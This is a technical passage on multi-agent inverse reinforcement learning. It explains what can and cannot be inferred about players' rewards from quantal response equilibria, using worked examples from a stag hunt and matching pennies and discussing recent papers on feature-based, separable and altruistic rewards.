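Developers who already know a conversation's total reward can divide it among the turns. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) does this with potential-based shaping, setting the potential to zero at the beginning and end so that each conversation's total stays the same. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead learns log-ratio rewards from the outcomes of conversations. In its experiments, rewards for whole turns settled much faster during training than rewards for single tokens, which varied widely. Adding up the token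 rewards in a turn cancels the values between tokens, so the sum doesn't depend on how the reward is divided within the turn.

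## Several agents: rewards behind a quantal response equilibrium

The best action for a driver, firm or card player depends on what others do, so an observer inferring their rewards has to consider the others' behavior too. If every player is soft-optimal given how the others act, the single-agent theorem still applies to each one, but it determines only an average of that player's rewards over what the others might do.

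### Markov games and equilibrium

A Markov game is an MDP with several players. In each state s, all players see s and choose their actions at the same time. If the joint action is a = (a₁, …, a_n), player i gets a reward r_i(s,a), and the game moves to state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). Each player i has a policy π_i(a_i|s), and the players randomize independently.

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of policies in which each player's policy is soft-optimal against the others'. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 for one-shot games, in which the players choose once. There the condition is

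π_i(a_i) = exp(r̄_i(a_i)/λ) / Σ_{b_i} exp(r̄_i(b_i)/λ),

where r̄_i(a_i) is the average reward for a_i given how the others act. Each player's averages depend on the others' policies, so all the conditions have to hold together. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows, the multi-state version reduces to the soft Bellman equation when there is only one player. As λ goes to 0, QREs approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

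For example, suppose two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses a version of this game in which each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. Let the first hunter's temperature be 2 and the second's be 1. In the QRE, the first hunts stag with probability 0.784 and the second with probability 0.894. With this partner, the first hunter gets an average of 0.894 × 3 = 2.683 from stag and 0.106 from hare. The gap is 2.577, and the softmax rule at temperature 2 turns it into a probability of 0.784 for stag.

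### The averaged reward

If the other players' policies stay fixed, player i can treat their actions as part of the environment's randomness. Write a_−i for the others' actions and π_−i for their joint probability. Player i then faces an MDP with averaged rewards and transitions:

r̄_i(s,a_i) = Σ_{a_−i} π_−i(a_−i|s) r_i(s,a),

T̄_i(s'|s,a_i) = Σ_{a_−i} π_−i(a_−i|s) T(s'|s,a).

In a QRE, π_i is soft-optimal in this MDP, so the single-agent theorem gives

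r̄_i(s,a_i) = λ log π_i(a_i|s) + v_i(s) − γĒ_i[v_i(s')],

where Ē_i uses the averaged transitions and v_i can be any function of the state. The observer needs to know the other players' policies but not their rewards. With a finite horizon, v_i can also depend on time.

The individual rewards are more ambiguous. Player i's policy fits every reward of the form

r_i(s,a) = λ log π_i(a_i|s) + v_i(s) − γE[v_i(s')] + z_i(s,a),

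where z_i can be any function that averages zero over the others' actions, for each state and each action of player i. The others' actions are like the late bus in the earlier example, because player i learns about them only after choosing.

The first hunter's policy determines only the average advantage of stag over hare, which is 2.577. The table shows three sets of payoffs with this average. The last column gives the probability that the hunter would choose stag if the partner always hunted hare.

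| Advantage of stag if the partner hunts stag | Advantage of stag if the partner hunts hare | Average advantage | Probability of stag if the partner always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | −1 (true) | 2.58 | 0.38 |
| 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 7.46 | 2.58 | 0.98 |

The first hunter wants to do whatever the partner does, the second doesn't care what the partner does, and the third especially likes hunting stag alone. An observer can still compare policies for this hunter, but only while the partner's policy stays the same.

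Freihaut and Ramponi contrast this with the case where the hunters have no entropy bonus and always hunt stag. Their behavior shows only that stag is at least as good as hare when the partner hunts stag. The payoffs when the partner hunts hare could be anything. With an entropy bonus, the partner sometimes hunts hare, so those payoffs also affect the policy, but only through one number that combines both cases.

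If the observer also knows that the two hunters have the same payoffs, the second hunter's policy supplies another equation. Let x be the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. The equations are

0.894x − 0.106y = 2.577,

0.784x − 0.216y = 2.136,

which give x = 3 and y = 1. This works because the hunters' different temperatures lead them to act differently. If they had the same temperature and the same policy, the two equations would be identical. Even with two different equations, the four payoffs themselves remain unknown, because only differences between stag and hare affect behavior.

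Freihaut and Ramponi turn the averaged formula into one for individual rewards in two-player games. Write π₁(a|s) and π₂(b|s) for the two policies. The observer chooses player 1's rewards freely for all but one of player 2's actions, then solves for the last:

r₁(s,a,b) = (r̄₁(s,a) − Σ_{b'≠b} π₂(b'|s) r₁(s,a,b')) / π₂(b|s).

The formula restates the condition on the average, so it can't determine the rewards the observer has to supply. The division also magnifies errors if player 2 rarely takes action b. In the hunting example, an error of 0.1 in the average advantage would become an error of about 0.95 in the advantage when the partner hunts hare. The paper's bound on how much data the observer needs grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability makes the bound 16 times as large.

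### Two players who choose evenly

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 gets r and player 2 gets −r. Both policies therefore provide information about the same function, but they can still leave much of it undetermined.

Suppose each player has two actions in a one-shot game, and both choose evenly. Let player 1's payoffs be (k, l) in the first row and (m, n) in the second, where player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column. Player 1 is indifferent only if the rows have the same sum, and player 2 only if the columns do:

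k + l = m + n and k + m = l + n.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives l − m = m − l, so l = m and therefore k = n. The payoff matrices that fit are exactly those with rows (x, y) and (y, x), for any x and y. They include very different games:

- If x = y, nothing is at stake.
- If x = 1 and y = −1, the game is matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin and player 1 wins if the sides match.
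- If x = 1,000 and y = −1,000, it is matching pennies for a thousand times as much.
- If x = −1 and y = 1, player 1 wins if the sides differ.

Garrido-Merchán points out that play in matching pennies is uniform at every temperature, since both actions have an average payoff of zero against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability. Even an observer who knows the temperature therefore can't tell how much the players care about winning, or which of them wants the coins to match.

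### Counting equations and unknowns

For a two-player game in which player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, each player's reward has mn entries per state. The policies supply m − 1 and n − 1 independent log-ratios. In a zero-sum game, both sets of log-ratios restrict the same mn entries, which leaves

mn − (m − 1) − (n − 1) = (m − 1)(n − 1) + 1

undetermined numbers per state. In a general-sum game, where the two reward functions can be unrelated, player 1's reward has mn − (m − 1) undetermined numbers per state. One of these corresponds to v₁(s) and the other m(n − 1) to z₁. The table gives the totals for one state when both players have the same number of actions.

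| Actions per player | Entries in one payoff matrix | Log-ratios from both policies | Undetermined, zero-sum | Undetermined, general-sum (both players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 17 | 42 |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 82 | 182 |

For a single agent, adding actions reduces the share of the reward that the policy leaves undetermined. In a game, adding actions increases that share, because each player's reward depends on the combination of all players' actions, while each policy covers only one player's actions. Adding players increases the share further. With four players and five actions each, one player's reward has 625 entries per state, and that player's policy provides four independent numbers per state.

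### Separable rewards

To reduce this ambiguity, Freihaut and Ramponi consider rewards that are linearly separable, meaning that

r(s,a,b) = g(s,a) + h(s,b).

Each player's action then contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other player does. In a one-shot zero-sum game, this assumption determines the payoffs up to a constant c:

r(a,b) = λ log π₁(a) − λ log π₂(b) + c.

Averaging player 1's payoff r over b gives λ log π₁(a) plus a constant, which matches the softmax rule. Player 2's payoff is −r, and averaging it over a gives λ log π₂(b) plus a constant.

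The formula works for any two policies with full support, so the observer can't test separability by watching one equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán's monograph has a zero-sum game in which player 1's payoffs are (2, −1) in the first row and (−1, 1) in the second. At λ = 1, player 1 takes the first action with probability 0.489 and player 2 with probability 0.391. A separable game with rows (0.22, −0.22) and (0.27, −0.17) leads to the same behavior. Player 1's better row depends on player 2's action in the original game, while in the separable game the second row is always better by 0.045. For matching pennies, the separable game that explains the behavior has the same payoff for every pair of actions.

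With several states, Freihaut and Ramponi show that the equations for g in each state have rank one less than the number of actions, and conclude that the reward is identifiable up to an additive constant. That calculation treats the value function v as given, but the observer doesn't know it. For every choice of v, exactly one separable reward fits, so |S| values remain free, the same number as for a single agent.

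Separability helps less in general-sum games. Player 1's policy reveals g up to a function of the state, but not how h varies with b. In a one-shot game, for example, a worker may benefit from a colleague's effort, but that benefit doesn't affect the worker's own choice of effort. In a zero-sum game, player 2's policy reveals how h varies with b, because whatever player 1 gains from b is player 2's loss.

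### Zero-sum games with a few payoff features

Another approach is to assume that payoffs depend on a few known features. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, write the payoff in a one-shot zero-sum game as

r(a,b) = φ(a,b)·θ,

where φ(a,b) is a list of d features and θ contains their unknown weights. Taking action 1 as the reference for both players, the equilibrium conditions become

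Σ_b π₂(b)(φ(a,b) − φ(1,b))·θ = λ log(π₁(a)/π₁(1)) for each a ≠ 1,

Σ_a π₁(a)(φ(a,b) − φ(a,1))·θ = −λ log(π₂(b)/π₂(1)) for each b ≠ 1.

These are m + n − 2 linear equations in d unknowns. The policies determine θ if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank d, which requires d to be at most m + n − 2. Using a separate feature for every combination of actions would make d = mn, which always exceeds this limit.

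Suppose an observer knows the relative payoffs in the game with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) but not the stakes, which leaves one unknown multiplier θ. Player 2's policy gives 0.44θ = 0.44, so θ = 1. Player 1's policy gives −0.045θ = −0.045, which agrees, but its small coefficient makes it much more sensitive to estimation errors. In matching pennies, both coefficients are zero when the players choose evenly, so the equations don't determine the stakes. The rank therefore depends on how the players act as well as on the features.

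To estimate θ, Liao and colleagues count how often each player takes each action, insert these frequencies into the equations and solve by least squares. If the rank is too low, their algorithm instead returns the set of every θ that nearly satisfies the equations and whose length is below a chosen limit. As the data grows, this set converges to the set of all θ that satisfy the equations exactly and stay within the length limit. When a single answer is needed, they suggest choosing the shortest θ. Like the smallest-reward normalizations for single agents, this choice need not match the true reward. In matching pennies with a separate feature for each combination of actions, for example, the shortest answer is a matrix of zeros.

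They tested both cases in simulated one-shot games at a temperature of 2, using 1,000 to 1 million observations and 100 repetitions for each sample size. In the first game, the players had 4 and 6 actions and θ had two components. The errors in θ and in the payoffs fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. In the second game, both players had 6 actions and θ had six components. Ten equations could have been enough to determine the six components, but they didn't have full rank. The recovered payoffs did not converge to the true ones, although the equilibrium computed from them did converge to the observed behavior.

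### Features in games with several states

Liao and colleagues extend the method to finite-horizon zero-sum Markov games. They subtract the opponent's entropy bonus from each player's objective, which keeps the game zero-sum with the bonuses included. Each player then has an incentive to steer toward states where the opponent acts predictably. Liao and colleagues assume rewards, transition probabilities and soft action values are all linear in the same d features, with weights that can change at each step.

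For each time step h, the observer collects the equations from all states in one system for the soft action values Q_h. Proposition 3.4 in the paper states that the policies determine these values uniquely exactly when the system has rank d at every step. The reward then follows from

r_h(s,a,b) = Q_h(s,a,b) − γE[V_{h+1}(s')].

According to Proposition 3.5, r_h is unique exactly when the rank is d at step h and all later steps.

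Both propositions need a correction, because the rank cannot reach d under the paper's assumptions. Transition probabilities sum to one, so if they are linear in the features, some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and joint action. Adding a multiple of this sum to Q_h shifts all action values by the same constant, which cancels from every equation. The highest possible rank is therefore d − 1, which determines Q_h up to a constant.

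Proposition 3.5 also requires the rank condition at more steps than necessary. The observer can calculate V_{h+1} from Q_{h+1} and the two policies, so a rank of d − 1 at steps h and h + 1 is enough to determine r_h up to a constant. For the reward at the last step, a rank of d − 1 at that step is enough.

Without features, potential shaping would leave at least |S| values free at each step. The features can remove this freedom only if they can represent no function of the state other than a constant. Any other function of the state that they can represent also cancels from the equations and lowers the rank further. As in the single-agent case, the observer can't confirm from the policies that they chose the right features.

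The simulated Markov game had four states, five actions per player and six steps, with two features and a temperature of 2. The table shows errors averaged over 100 repetitions. The policy error is the sum of the two players' total variation distances, each of which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities.

| Sample size | Reward error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
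| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that their method is statistically consistent, but the evidence is stronger for the policies than for the rewards. Between 50,000 and 100,000 samples, the policy error fell by 27%, close to the 29% expected if errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The reward error fell by only 8%, which suggests that some of it might remain even with unlimited data.

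These methods require a known temperature, but *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) also estimates the temperature, assuming the length of θ is known.

### Watching a player against different opponents

Observing player 1's response to a change in the opponent's behavior can provide information about rewards that a single equilibrium does not. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, and player 1 knows this. For payoffs with rows (x, y) and (y, x), the advantage of heads over tails is now 0.4(x − y). At λ = 1, player 1 would still choose evenly if x = y, but would show heads with probability 0.69 in ordinary matching pennies, as Garrido-Merchán calculates. An observer can therefore recover x − y, including its sign, from player 1's response.

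In a one-shot game, player 1's expected payoff from each action is an average of the same payoffs, weighted by player 2's strategy. If player 2 has n actions, player 1's responses to n linearly independent strategies determine the payoff differences between player 1's actions against each action of player 2. Player 1's payoffs are then known up to an amount that depends only on player 2's action, and this amount never affects what player 1 does.

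*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) applies this idea to games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. For example, the leader might be a wildlife agency that plans ranger patrols, and the follower a poacher. The agency wants to learn the poacher's reward so that it can choose the best patrols. The paper proves that in some games, no method based on responses to a single fixed strategy can guarantee the leader a good strategy, even with unlimited data. This is because the same responses can fit different follower rewards, for which the leader should act very differently.

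Their algorithm instead chooses leader strategies that are likely to reveal useful information about the follower. For a reward with d features, the leader's loss from acting on the estimated reward after K interactions is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can reduce the worst-case loss faster than 1/√K. The approach requires that the observer can control the leader, and that the follower knows the leader's strategy and responds to it softly.

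When the observer can't control anyone's strategy, they may be able to watch the same people in different groups. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study players who care about one another. Each player has an intrinsic reward ρ_i(s,a_i) that depends only on the state and their own action, and their full reward is

r_i(s,a) = ρ_i(s,a_i) + (α_i/(n − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} ρ_k(s,a_k).

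The altruism level α_i is zero for a selfish player, positive for one who wants the others to do well, and negative for one who wants to harm them. Two players play a zero-sum game when α₁ = α₂ = −1 and have the same reward when α₁ = α₂ = 1.

Player i's current action does not affect the other players' immediate intrinsic rewards, so it can help or harm those players only by changing the next state. In a one-shot game, a selfish player and an altruistic one with the same intrinsic reward would therefore act identically.

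Even when the altruism levels are known, observing one group doesn't uniquely determine the intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that these rewards are determined up to potential shaping, using the transitions averaged over the other players' actions, which is correct for selfish players. For an altruistic player, the others' rewards add a further unknown function of the state.

A second group can serve as a second environment by giving the player different averaged transitions. For selfish players, the rank test of Rolland and colleagues then shows whether the policies determine the intrinsic reward up to a constant. But if the other players don't affect transitions, both groups provide the same information. Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that altruistic players' rewards are also identifiable up to constants if the observer sees every player in two groups and the rank condition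 holds for each pair of groups. In a two-player game, three people can form three groups of two, so each person appears in two groups.

### Games with several equilibria

A single agent with a given reward has only one soft-optimal policy, and a zero-sum game likewise has only one QRE. Suppose a one-shot zero-sum game had two QREs. Equilibria of such games are interchangeable, so player 1's policies from both would be soft-optimal against the same policy of player 2. But player 1 has only one soft-optimal response to that policy, so the two policies must be the same. The same argument applies to player 2.

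The contraction argument also applies to zero-sum Markov games in which each player's objective subtracts the opponent's bonus. The update rule replaces the log-sum-exp with the equilibrium value of the one-shot game whose payoffs are Q(s,a,b). Changing each payoff by at most ε changes that value by at most ε, so with discounting, each update again brings any two guesses closer together.

Freihaut and Ramponi and Villin and Dimitrakakis both state that entropy regularization makes the equilibrium unique in general-sum games too. The hunting game is a counterexample. If both hunters have a temperature of 0.25, each hunts stag with probability p in equilibrium, where

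p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4p − 1)/0.25)).

This equation has three solutions: 0.028, 0.133 and 0.999994. A hunter will usually hunt whichever animal they expect their partner to hunt. The game has three equilibria when the hunters' common temperature is below about 0.28, and one above that. More generally, a high enough temperature guarantees a unique QRE, because each player then responds only weakly to changes in the others' behavior.

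The formula for the averaged reward doesn't require a unique equilibrium. It requires only that each player has a single soft-optimal policy once the others' policies are fixed, and that the observer can see the policies being played. Multiple equilibria cause problems for methods that predict behavior under each candidate reward. When a reward has several equilibria, such a method needs a rule for choosing among them, and the wrong rule could lead it to reject the true reward.

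Combining data from groups in different equilibria can also lead to wrong reward estimates. Suppose half the pairs of hunters are in the equilibrium where they almost always hunt stag, and half are in the one where they rarely do. Overall, each hunter chooses stag about 51% of the time. An observer who treated this as a single equilibrium, and who knew that the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare is 1, would infer that the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag is 0.97 instead of 3. The observer could detect the mistake from the joint actions, because partners would make the same choice about 97% of the time, whereas independent hunters with these frequencies would match half the time.

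If the observer can separate the two kinds of pairs, the two equilibria together determine both advantages. The hunters have the same payoffs in both but face partners who play differently, so the two policies give two equations. But estimating the second equation takes a huge amount of data, because hunters in the stag equilibrium choose hare only about once in 160,000 hunts.

Predicting behavior after a change remains difficult even if the observer knows every payoff. If the hunters' temperature fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the game would have three equilibria instead of one, and the observer could not tell from the payoffs alone which one the hunters would reach.
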